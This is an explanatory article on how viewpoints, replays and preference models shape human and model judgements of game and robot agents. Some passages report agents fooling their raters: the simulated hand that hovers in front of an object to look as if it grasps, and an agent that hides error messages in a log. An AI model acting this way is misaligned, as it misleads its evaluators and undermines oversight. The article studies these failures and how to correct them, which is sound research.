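# Rater viewpoints and replay interfaces for judging game agents

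## What raters can be shown, and what the agent itself perceives

A game agent is a program that plays in a video game or simulated world. It receives a description of what is happening, usually the screen image, and sends back key presses, mouse movements or other commands. Researchers use game agents to study how machines follow instructions and navigate, and game studios want them as opponents, companions and testers.

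A few lines of code can judge whether an agent did well if the software reports the relevant facts, such as whether a cube has left the floor. Commercial games mostly don't report such facts. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays many different games. For tasks that a program couldn't easily score, the team used human raters, who watched videos of the agent and judged it. Raters don't always agree, so the team collected five independent ratings for each video.

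Researchers also use ratings to train agents. They usually train a network called a reward model on raters' judgements until it can score behaviour without the raters, then use its scores to train the agent. The SIMA Team instead used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, as the scorer, and reworded its instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. Gemini gives each video between 0 and 100 points, and 50 counts as success. It scores directedness, among other things, meaning that the agent did nothing unnecessary. But whether looking into an empty cupboard was unnecessary depends on what the agent knew when it opened the door, and a video may not make that clear.

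### Three ways to ask for a judgement

The simplest question to ask raters is whether the agent carried out its instruction. They can answer it quickly, but their answer doesn't describe how the agent reached that result.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater watches two recordings and picks the better one. *Video2World* (2026), which compares programs that rebuild filmed scenes as simulations, gave its raters five options: A better, B better, equivalent, both poor, and unable to judge. Raters had to play at least 90% of each video before they could state a preference. An "unable to judge" option lets raters report that the footage isn't enough to decide, though two comparisons in which all three raters chose it involved simulations that had failed to build.

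To turn comparisons into scores, researchers generally use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each recording gets a score s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

When two recordings have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring recording to about 73%, and a lead of three raises it to about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every recording's score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recordings raters preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.

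Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied the whole procedure to Bleeding Edge, a team fighting game where a player starts on a small island and leaves it by one of three jump pads. They wanted an agent that always took the same pad. Instead of human raters, they used a rule that ranked episodes reaching the preferred pad first, then those reaching another pad, then those reaching none, with the shorter episode winning ties. With about a hundred comparisons, a reward model built on the agent's own network predicted over 90% of the preferences on recordings it had not trained on. They then used its scores to train the agent to head consistently for the left-hand pad.

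Comparison works less well when episodes have little in common. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) found its five-minute episodes too dissimilar to rank because they differed in their rooms, tasks and conversations. Raters instead watched each episode from the agent's point of view and marked moments as positive where the agent made progress and negative where it slipped back. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but it compares two moments in one recording rather than two recordings. A positive mark between an earlier and a later moment counts as a preference for the later one. The team warned that people may judge each moment locally, and that an agent may then avoid any step that raters often mark as a setback, even when that step is the only way to the goal. Walking off to look for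 something is a likely example of such a step.

### A key in a house

Suppose an agent in the hall of a house has been told to find a key. Another character, out of the agent's sight, drops the key on the kitchen table, where it lands with a clatter behind a fruit bowl. The agent enters the bedroom, turns round once and comes out. It looks into the study, goes back into the bedroom, and then goes into the kitchen, where it walks round the table and picks up the key.

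The state is everything true in the game world at a given moment, whether or not anyone sees it, including where the key lies, which doors are open and which way the agent faces. The agent's inputs are the part of the state that the program receives, and they vary a lot depending on how the agent was built. In ObjectNav, a standard research task in which an agent has to find an object such as a chair in an unfamiliar building, agents typically get colour and depth images from their own position, plus their location and heading relative to the start (*Stubborn*, 2022). They don't get a map (*Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav*, 2021). SIMA 2 gets colour video frames and text, so it has to work out from the picture how far it has walked, while an ObjectNav agent can read this from its inputs. Neither agent receives sound.

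An agent may also remember less of the play than a rater does. The Bleeding Edge agent works from its last 32 frames at ten frames a second, or about three seconds of play. By the time an agent like that comes out of the study, it has no frames left of the bedroom. Its return there looks careless to anyone who watched the first visit, but nothing in its inputs distinguishes the second visit from a first. SIMA 2 also keeps its own earlier reasoning and replies alongside the frames, which helps, though the SIMA Team still calls its memory relatively short.

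The rater's view, the last one, is what appears on the rater's screen and what the rater remembers of it. Partial observability means receiving only part of the state, and it applies to both the agent in the house and most of the people who judge it.

### The views

First-person footage is seen from the position of the agent's eyes, so if the key never enters the frame, the agent never had it in view. No other camera shows this as directly. *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for video generators that a user can steer, distinguishes first-person scenes with a visible tool or robot arm from those that contain only the surroundings. When no hand is visible, a rater has to infer from the key's disappearance that the agent picked it up.

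A third-person camera shows the agent's body from outside, usually from behind. In first person a rotation changes the heading, whereas in third person, as Ying and colleagues define it, the camera swings around the body. A character can therefore stand still while its player looks around the room. Bleeding Edge works this way, and the agent steers the camera, so the third-person picture is its input. If a rater watches the same episode from a camera locked behind the character's back, the rater can't see the agent looking around, and the character seems to be waiting. The raised camera may also show the key over the fruit bowl when the character's eyes could not see it. In other cases, a wall or the character's own body may block the key from the camera. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a study of household preferences, chose first-person footage partly because third-person views are often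 blocked in this way.

Top-down views show the area from above, either as video with the roof removed or as a path on a floor plan. According to *Point of View* (2026), robotics researchers use this view most often when they design and tune navigation. It makes detours easy to see. The usual efficiency score for ObjectNav also reflects detours, because it divides the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the path the agent walked. A failure scores zero. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) recommends this score for lack of a better one. Computing the shortest path requires knowing where the object is, which the agent doesn't know. The paper also acknowledges that turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. A path on a floor plan doesn't show these turns either, because the agent's position doesn't change.

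A spectator view, which comes from broadcasting, is a camera that can show places and facts hidden from the player. Mike Morhaime, then head of the StarCraft publisher Blizzard, told a panel that observers "get to see all the information" and compared the appeal to poker's, PC Gamer reported. In the house, a spectator can watch the key land on the table while the agent is still in the hall.

Finally, a rater can look at the agent's inputs: the frames at the size the program received them, the depth images, the coordinates, and the text. For an ObjectNav agent, these include depth and position, which a first-person video leaves out, but not the key's actual location.

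| Question about the search | First-person | Third-person | Top-down or map | Spectator | Agent's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it touch the key? | Usually, if a hand is visible or the key leaves the table | Yes, unless the body blocks the hand | Nearness only, unless the map marks contact | Yes, with a close enough camera | Only if the images, or a text or touch signal, show it |
| Was the key in sight? | Yes, if it is in the frame | Uncertain: camera and eyes have different lines of sight | No: a floor plan omits the fruit bowl and often the heading | Only by switching to the agent's own view | Yes, for whatever images it received |
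| Was the route short? | Hard: the rater must piece together the floor plan | Hard, for the same reason | Yes | Yes, from an overview | Distance walked, if coordinates are included; not the shortest route |
| Had it already checked the room? | Yes, if the rater watched from the start and recognises the room | Entry yes, looking only in part | Entry yes, looking no | Entry yes, looking only in the agent's own view | What it received, yes; what it still remembered, no |
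| What did it hear? | Only if the footage has sound and the agent had it too | The same, and the microphone may be elsewhere | Nothing | Sound at the camera, perhaps not at the agent | Yes, if sound is among the inputs |

Every entry is a deduction from where the camera stands and which data the rater can open, not an experimental result, and real ratings may well contradict some of them. "In sight" can also be defined in more than one way, which a single row doesn't show. Batra and colleagues suggest that a single pixel of the object in the frame might count as visible. As an alternative, they describe "oracle-visibility", which only requires the agent to stop somewhere from which a well-aimed camera *could* show the object, so an agent could pass with its back to the key. The 2020 Habitat challenge, an ObjectNav competition, used this rule.

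### Video files and engine replays

A video file stores finished pictures, so the rater can pause it, slow it down and scrub (move freely backwards and forwards), but cannot change the camera's viewpoint. If the fruit bowl hid the key during recording, the rater cannot look behind it.

An engine replay stores game events, and the game redraws the episode from them. Unlike with video, viewers can choose the perspective, camera angle and speed afterwards, according to *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a paper on detecting cheats in shooter games. Games record these events in at least two ways. A StarCraft II replay stores the list of both players' actions. *StarCraftImage* (2024) explains that because the game is almost entirely deterministic, running those actions through the engine again recreates the match and its full state. Unreal Engine, which many studios use, records the data that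 the game would send to its players over a network. Epic Games' *Using the Replay System in Unreal Engine* lists commands to pause, change speed and jump to a given second. Anything the game doesn't send is missing from the recording unless the developers add it.

Replays that depend on the exact program that made them become unreliable as that program changes. *STARDATA* (2017), a collection of matches from the original StarCraft, warns that incompatible game versions can leave corrupted data, so it stores the extracted states. Unreal replays are less sensitive to version changes because the engine skips or fills in fields that have changed since the recording.

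Replays are useful for studying raters because one episode can yield several views. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) loads each StarCraft II replay in its matching game version and runs it once per player with the fog of war on, which hides whatever that player's units cannot see. This gives each player's own view of the same match. *Isekai3D SDG* (2026) does something similar for recorded 3D play, capturing the same moment from different cameras, in colour or depth, with the frames aligned. With tools like these, a researcher could show the key search to some raters from the agent's viewpoint and to others on a floor plan, while keeping everything else the same. Changing the camera cannot recover what the agent remembered, so researchers who need that must log the agent as well as the game.

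### Viewpoint mismatch

A viewpoint mismatch is a difference between what the rater sees and what the agent saw or remembered when it acted.

Sometimes the rater sees less than the agent perceives. An agent that can hear, for example, might walk straight from the hall to the kitchen because of the clatter there. To a rater watching silent footage, that looks like luck or cheating. Raters are especially likely to misjudge information-gathering actions, because their value lies in what the agent learns. When the agent turns in the bedroom, it learns that the key isn't there, but to the rater the turn seems to accomplish nothing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works out the theory of raters who see part of the state and form a belief about the rest.

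Sometimes the rater sees more than the agent does. If a map marks the key, each step towards the bedroom looks like a mistake. Scrubbing can have the same effect, even in first-person footage, because a rater who has already jumped to the end watches the bedroom scene knowing about the kitchen table. StarCraft audiences seem to enjoy a gap in knowledge whether they or the player know more. *Starcraft from the stands* (2011) drew on over a hundred stories from spectators, and Slashdot's *Why People Watch StarCraft, Instead of Playing* summarises the researchers' theory that sometimes the audience watches an army walk into a trap it doesn't know about, and sometimes a player has a plan that the audience is eager to discover. A floor plan with the key marked creates both kinds of gap, since it shows the key but leaves out the glance.

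How much a rater should see depends on the question. More information helps when checking whether the agent picked up the right key, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* urges researchers to let evaluators observe the full state where they can. But to judge whether the bedroom was a sensible place to start searching, the rater should see only the information the agent had, because anything more invites hindsight. A rater who simply picks the better of two recordings answers both questions at once, and the two answers can't be separated in the resulting Bradley-Terry score. In Bleeding Edge, the rule that shorter episodes win did no obvious harm because the jump pads never move. If a key's location changes each episode, the same rule favours whichever agent happened to search the right room first.

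## A simulated robot hand filmed by one fixed camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017) describes an early case of raters who saw too little. OpenAI and DeepMind had built a system that learned tasks from people's pairwise comparisons, with no score from the game or simulator. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

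The agent could learn to put the hand in front of the object without any notion of a camera or a rater. An untrained agent moves at random, and in some clips the hand will probably drift into that position. A rater who mistakes this for a grasp, or the start of one, prefers that clip. The reward model then scores such positions higher, the agent learns to reach them more often, and raters see more of them. The case is good evidence that this can happen, but OpenAI described it only in a few sentences and an animation, without figures on how many raters made this mistake or for how long, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

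The raters and the reward model also worked from different data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, which covers the same method, describes a reward model that takes the agent's observations and actions as input, while raters watch a rendered clip. Such a model may well receive the exact position of the hand, but that doesn't help if the raters mistakenly thought they were looking at a grasp.

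### Why one camera couldn't settle depth

A camera flattens the scene. In the simplest model of a camera, a point at sideways offset X, height Y and distance Z appears in the picture at

(f × X / Z, f × Y / Z)

where f is a constant of the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z together changes nothing, so all the points along one line of sight land on the same spot. If the object is a metre from the camera and the hand moves from there to 90 centimetres, the hand looks only 11% larger. A rater will hardly notice that without something to compare it with.

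Raters can't tell a grasp from a hover by whether the hand covers part of the object. This shows only that the hand is nearer to the camera, and in a real grasp some of the fingers are in front of the object too. People usually use both eyes or move their heads to help judge depth, but neither works for video from a fixed camera on a flat screen. Shadows can help if the simulator draws them well. The most reliable sign of a grasp is that the object moves when the hand does, but the clip may end before this happens.

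OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. Lines at fixed places can work like a ruler, because raters can compare the positions of the hand and the object along them. OpenAI presented this change to the picture as a fix for this particular problem. A second camera at the side would have been another option. Lines of sight from two different places cross only at the object, so a hand that covers the object in both pictures must be close to it. Raters would still have to judge whether the fingers were holding anything.

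### What a clip of one or two seconds hides

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then showed them pairs of one- to two-second clips. The contractors could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

The "unable to compare" option doesn't help when a rater is mistakenly sure that the hand has closed on the object. When a rater does choose it, the system discards the pair, so the agent isn't penalized for an ambiguous pose. The system allows for some error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but mistaking a hover for a grasp biases the ratings in the same direction every time, and the reward model learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

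The choice of pairs could make this worse. The system trains several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and shows raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Once all the models score hovering highly, raters are less likely to see the pairs that might expose the error.

The two clips in a pair almost always start from different situations, and the rater doesn't see what happened before or after either one. Another second of the hand clip might show whether the object rises with the hand. In the search for a key, a clip of the agent turning in the bedroom doesn't show whether this is its first or second visit, or where it goes next. The reward model adds up the reward within each clip and fits the totals to the raters' choices. An action that helps after the clip ends can therefore get credit for that only if the rater guesses that it will help.

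The paper reports that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and that in Atari games they were often easier to judge because they gave more context. The team suspected that confusing short clips were one reason its agent never got past the first level of Q*bert with human feedback. Short clips were still a reasonable choice because comparing whole episodes, as some earlier researchers had done, would have taken about ten times as much human time per comparison. Using whole episodes also raises the problem of how people move through a long recording.

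Later work on chatbots suggests that showing raters the consequences can matter a lot. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. When raters judged it straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but the real value of the purchases to the customer fell below zero. When raters first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, satisfaction and real value rose together. A language model played the customer in most of this work, though a study with people gave similar results. The simulation didn't have to be perfect, because its errors were independent of what the assistant had told the customer, so the assistant couldn't gain by overselling. The equivalent for the robot hand would be to run the simulator a little longer, lift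 the arm, and let the rater see whether the object comes with it.

### The return as it looks

Leon Lang and colleagues worked out a general theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let s be everything that happens in an episode, and let G(s) be its return, meaning the total reward it deserves. The rater sees only a recording, o. The rater's belief, B(s′ | o), assigns a probability to each course of events s′ that could lie behind the recording. The return as it looks to the rater is the average over those possibilities:

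G_looks(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Raters' choices between recordings then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_looks as the score. Given unlimited comparisons, an ordinary reward model learns how good each episode looks compared with the others, and training on it favours whatever behaviour looks best on average.

If an episode looks better than it is, the difference is its overestimation error. If it looks worse than it is, the difference is its underestimation error. Averaged over all the episodes that a behaviour produces,

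apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The theorem covers cases where the behaviour that looks best differs from the one that is truly best. In these cases, the best-looking behaviour must have more overestimation than the truly best one, less underestimation, or both. The paper calls the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*, which typically involves an agent giving up real value to make a good impression. The proof needs little more than the equation above. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one lowers the true value and raises the apparent value, and only the two errors can account for that. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the net error in the agent's favour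 must grow by at least as much as the true value falls. "Deceptive" refers only to the effect on the rater's estimate, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to intend that effect.

The paper assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the same events always produce the same recording, and that a rater reads a given recording the same way whatever agent produced it. The last assumption matters most here. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider an ideally rational rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves, and for that rater apparent and true value coincide. Real people probably fall between this ideal rater and one who ignores which agent made the recording. After enough odd-looking clips, they may start to doubt that a hand in front of a ball is grasping it, as someone at OpenAI evidently did.

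The assumption about the agent fits a simulated hand that receives all the positions, but not an agent looking for a key. The theory doesn't represent what the agent knew, so it doesn't cover raters who see more than the agent. If only finding the key earns reward, all failed searches have the same return, whether they were sensible or careless.

### The hovering hand in numbers

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and a hover is worth 0. Both produce the same image, and raters who see it think there is a 0.8 probability that it shows a grasp. When the agent tries to grasp the object, it succeeds half the time and otherwise visibly misses, which is worth 0.

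Hovering always produces the ambiguous image, so its average rating is 0.8. Trying produces that image half the time, so its average rating is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An agent trained on the ratings will therefore hover, even though the true value of hovering is 0 and the true value of trying is 0.5.

More sceptical raters wouldn't change this. If they believed the image showed a real grasp with probability 0.1, hovering would have an expected value of 0.1 and trying to grasp would have 0.05. A real grasp and hovering produce the same image, so doubt lowers both values by the same factor, and hovering still avoids the visible misses. Only raters who never believe the image would be indifferent.

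Hovering instead of trying raises the average overestimation from 0 to 0.8, which is deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because underestimation falls from 0.1 to 0 while true value falls. The term is odd here because the hand does nothing to justify its behavior. Underestimation falls only because hovering has no value to underestimate.

Overjustification is easier to recognise if hovering is impossible. Suppose that after a successful grasp the agent can wave the object in front of the camera to remove all doubt, which lowers its reward by 0.1. The true value of this behaviour and its apparent value to raters are both 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Raters score it above a plain attempt, although the plain attempt has a higher true value.

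| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Try to grasp | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Try, then show the object | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on small software tasks with a simulated rater. In one task, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. In one version of the task, installing CUDA has a 10% chance of success, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But the log would look the same if the agent had tried, failed and hidden the error, and the rater considers this 90% likely. Stopping therefore looks worth −4.4 to the rater. Trying without hiding errors looks worth −2.5, which is its true value,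 so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail. Raters could similarly misjudge a game agent that has good reason to wait, if they take its stillness as a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Correcting for what raters believe

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues propose a reward model that includes the rater's beliefs. A high rating for the ambiguous image is then no longer taken to mean that whatever happened was good. Instead, the method infers rewards that would explain the rating, given what the rater probably thought was happening.

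For the hand, let g be the reward for a grasp and h the reward for a hover, with a visible miss fixed at 0. The ratings show that the ambiguous image looks worth 0.8, and the designers know that raters believe in the grasp with probability 0.8. This gives

0.8 × g + 0.2 × h = 0.8

The true rewards, g = 1 and h = 0, solve this equation. But so do g = 0 and h = 4, which would mean that the raters value hovering highly. Collecting more comparisons of the same images wouldn't show which solution is correct. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and they show that in some tasks it is so large that a reward can fit all the feedback and still produce very bad behaviour.

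Having raters also compare some clips in which the grasp is unmistakable can resolve the ambiguity. Their choices fix g at 1, and the equation then gives h = 0. The designers' estimate of the belief still has to be fairly accurate. If they assume 0.7 instead of 0.8, they get h = 0.33, and trying still has the higher return, at 0.5. If they assume 0.5, they get h = 0.6 and the agent goes back to hovering. The paper proves more generally that where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return.

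In the software tasks, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that accounted for the simulated rater's belief. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four settings. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained in that setting. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. These results are encouraging for a proof of concept, but the researchers knew the rater's belief exactly because they had written it. Real beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody watching a complex scene assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of states.

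Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the idea more realistic by having raters think in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". A rater's belief lists how strongly each feature seems to be present. They illustrate part of the theory with a two-by-two grid, inspired by the 2017 robot, where a hand earns reward by pressing a button on its own square. The rater looks from below and can't tell the upper square in a column from the lower one. Mirrored episodes therefore look identical, and the ratings can't rule out a reward that favours pressing in one arrangement and penalises it in the mirror image. This ambiguity disappears if the designers can assume that the rater doesn't care about the orientation of the scene.

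Lang and Forré also sketch a practical method. A large pretrained model processes the clip that the rater saw, and a simple scoring rule learns to predict the rating from the model's internal features. The rule is then applied to the model's features for the full episode. Ideally, the rule links the high rating for a hover to the feature "grasp", which is absent from the full record of a hover. But this works only if the model misreads the clip as the rater did. If it detects the gap between hand and ball, the rule again learns to rate hovering highly. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this part of the proposal speculative and leave the experiments to others. The method also requires that raters recognise each kind of failure in at least some recordings, so it would fail too if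 the camera never revealed a hover.

Li and colleagues doubt that modelling beliefs will carry over to open-ended tasks, because somebody has to specify the possible beliefs by hand. Working with language-model agents, they train a second model to read the agent's entire record and report deception, and a verifier checks each report before it lowers the agent's reward. In a role-playing test, this reduced deception 26% more effectively than the strongest alternative. Their proven guarantee assumes that the verifier's errors are limited. For the robot hand, the nearest equivalent would be a checker with access to the simulator's contact data. Where such data exist, this approach seems more promising than estimating what raters believed.

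Models increasingly do the judging, as Gemini does for SIMA 2, and they too can lack the view they need. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, assembled 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed from up to three cameras, and labelled whether each view was enough to judge the task. They tested 27 automated evaluators on these videos. The best ones ranked complete attempts well enough to select good recordings, but none signalled when the decisive view was missing. Designers can give a model a way to decline to judge, and at least one existing system, ProgressLM, can answer that a question is unanswerable. Without such an option, an automated judge that relies on a single fixed camera will probably score a hovering hand without warning that the view isn't enough to judge the task.

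## A search for a hidden object, watched from above

The raters of the robot hand needed to see more of the scene, but when an agent is searching for something, raters can also go wrong by seeing too much. Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case. A small example shows that raters who see everything can teach an agent to search badly even if they judge every clip fairly.

### Two rooms and one key

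Suppose an agent in a hall has to fetch a key from one of two rooms. With probability 0.4 the key is in the near room, which takes 2 minutes to check and return from. With probability 0.6 it is in the far room, which takes 6 minutes. The agent knows these figures but not where the key is. If it tries the near room first, it needs 2 minutes when the key is there and 8 when it isn't, so the average is

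0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 minutes

If it tries the far room first, the average is

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 minutes

The near room is therefore the right place to start, even though the key is more likely to be in the far one.

Now a rater watches from above, on a map that marks the key. Each comparison pairs two clips from the same house, with the key in the same place. One agent sets off for the near room, the other sets off for the far room, and both clips end there. The rater judges them by how many minutes each agent still needs. If the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula at one unit of score per minute, an agent with a six-minute lead wins 1 / (1 + exp(−6)) = 99.8% of comparisons, and an agent that is two minutes behind wins 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 11.9%. Over all episodes, the agent that starts with the near room wins

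0.4 × 99.8% + 0.6 × 11.9% = 47%

| | Key in near room | Key in far room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes needed, near room first | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Minutes needed, far room first | 8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Near-first wins, if the rater sees the key | 99.8% | 11.9% | 47% |
| Near-first wins, if the rater knows only what the agent knows | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The labels are accurate for their episodes. The rater picks the agent that would finish sooner 99.8% of the time when the key is near and 88.1% of the time when it is far. But the reward model receives only the agent's inputs, which at this point are the same wherever the key is. It therefore has to give "sets off for the near room" a single score, which is about 0.12 lower than the far room's score to match the 47%. An agent trained on these scores will start with the far room and take 1.2 minutes longer on average.

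A rater who knows only what the agent knows would compare 5.6 minutes with 6.8. A 1.2-minute lead wins 77% of comparisons, so the reward model learns the right order.

### Why accurate comparisons give the wrong order

Starting with the near room saves 6 minutes in 40% of episodes and loses 2 minutes in the other 60%, for an average saving of 1.2 minutes per episode. But each comparison records only which agent won. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, win rates still partly reflect the size of a lead, because close contests produce more upsets, but no win rate can exceed 100%. The six-minute lead puts the near-first agent's win rate 49.8 percentage points above 50%, and the two-minute deficit puts it 38.1 points below. A difference three times as large in minutes therefore has only about 1.3 times the effect on the votes. That is too little to make up for the six-minute leads being less frequent,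 so the near-first agent gets less than half the votes overall.

More discerning raters make this worse. The near-first agent would win 54% of comparisons if raters responded half as strongly to each minute, and so made more mistakes, but only 41% if they responded twice as strongly. If raters never made a mistake, it would win 40%, the probability that the key is in the near room. Such raters would teach the agent to go to the most likely room first, however far away it was.

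Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of this problem. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, and they list partial observability as one source of it. Here, the hidden context is the key's location. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, a reward model ranks the options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

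Borda count of A = the average probability that raters prefer A to another option

With two options, this means the majority wins. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but a minority badly needs that information. The chatbot leaves it out, even though including it would do more good on average.

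Siththaranjan and colleagues can guarantee the right order when the hidden context affects every option independently and in the same way. The key search doesn't meet these conditions, because the key's location changes the near-first time by six minutes and the far-first time by two, in opposite directions. A better way of fitting the reward model wouldn't reliably help, because their paper also proves that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

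Researchers could instead ask the same raters, with the same map, to write down how many minutes each agent still needed. A model fitted to those numbers by least squares would learn the averages, 5.6 and 6.8 minutes, so the raters' seeing the key would not lead it to rank the agents in the wrong order.

Pairing clips from different episodes helps in this example too, although matching the episodes looks like the fairer design. If the key's location varies independently between the two clips, the near-first agent wins 56% of comparisons. The fitted gap is still much too small, at 0.23 units instead of 1.2, but it has the right sign. Christiano and colleagues' system would have avoided this reversal because the two clips it compared almost always started from different situations.

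Researchers may not know that their data contain a hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tried it on chatbot data in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When they trained on each half separately, the model's inputs explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores, but on the combined data this fell to 53%. With enough varied clips of a search, a similar drop might show that raters were responding to something the agent couldn't see, but it wouldn't show which room the agent should try first.

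### Judging the whole episode by time taken

The reversal also disappears if raters watch each episode to the end and judge it by how long it took. The reward model then receives the agent's inputs for the whole episode, including the moment when the agent picks up the key. A near-first search that succeeds after 2 minutes now produces a different recording from one that succeeds after 8, so the model can score them differently.

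If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula at one unit per minute, the fitted scores differ by one unit for every minute. Training the agent on these scores averages them over many episodes, and near-first correctly comes out 1.2 units ahead. This works because, with whole episodes, the reward model estimates the value of each result before the averaging. The short clips mixed votes from different key locations before anyone had worked out how much each win was worth.

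Any single comparison still favours the luckier agent. This luck evens out over many episodes, but an agent that wins over only a handful may not be the better searcher.

The method also needs raters who sometimes make mistakes, because the size of a lead shows up only in how often they pick the slower episode. If they always pick the faster one, their comparisons give only a ranking. The fitted scores might then treat a two-minute gap and a six-minute gap as equal, and the reversal could return. When only time matters, it is safer to skip the comparisons and score episodes by their time.

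### Waiting, looking around and skipping a room

Suppose the agent hears someone moving about and stands still until it can tell which room the sound comes from. A rater who sees the key on a map compares it with an agent that sets off at once. The second agent wins by the few seconds the first spent listening if it guesses the room correctly, and loses by several minutes if it guesses wrong. When correct guesses are more common than wrong ones, the comparisons can favour setting off at once, even if a short wait saves time on average.

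Looking around has the same pattern of frequent small delays and occasional large time savings. Turning on the spot takes a second or two and may prevent a trip into the wrong room, but the comparisons can train the agent not to do it. Instructing raters to mark down wandering would probably strengthen the bias.

Raters can give an agent too much credit for skipping a room, or too little. Suppose the agent checked the near room before the clip began, and now walks past its door to the far room. If the map marks the key in the far room, the rater approves, but would approve just as much of an agent that had never checked the near room. A reward model that receives only the clip can't distinguish these two agents either, so it may learn that walking past the near room is generally good. If another character moved the key into the near room after the agent's visit, the rater sees the agent walk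 past the key and marks down a sensible decision. If the map doesn't mark the key, a rater who has worked out that the near room should be searched first may think the agent forgot it. Showing the agent's path from the start of the episode would correct this last mistake.

### What people infer from a path

People who see the whole map can still take into account what an agent can and can't see, though the raters described so far judged by their own view. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed observers short animations, seen from above, of a student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, and a building hides the far spot. In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese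 truck there, and goes back to the Korean one, walking farther than necessary to reach it. The Mexican truck appeared nowhere in the scene, but the observers concluded that the student liked it best and had expected to find it behind the building.

Sixteen observers rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed about the far spot. The analysis covers 73 scenarios with different buildings, trucks and paths. Throughout each animation, the display marked the area the student could see, and observers had learned beforehand what the marking meant.

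The researchers compared the ratings with a model of an ideal observer, which works backwards from an action to the thoughts that could have produced it. For a single action, the model uses Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The observer starts with some idea of what the student might want and believe, works out what the student can see from where they stand and how that would change their beliefs, and then estimates how likely a reasonably efficient person with those beliefs would be to act this way. Across the individual scenarios, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of desires and 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs.

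Baker and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which the student knows where every truck is. A rater who forgot that the agent can't see the whole map would reason roughly this way. This version's predictions correlated fairly well with people's desire ratings (0.72) but not with their belief ratings (−0.02), so the observers evidently didn't assume that the student could see everything they saw. There is weaker evidence that the full model matches exactly how they reasoned, because a simple rule based on which way the student moved had a correlation of 0.77 for beliefs, about as good as the full model's, though it did much worse on desires (0.62).

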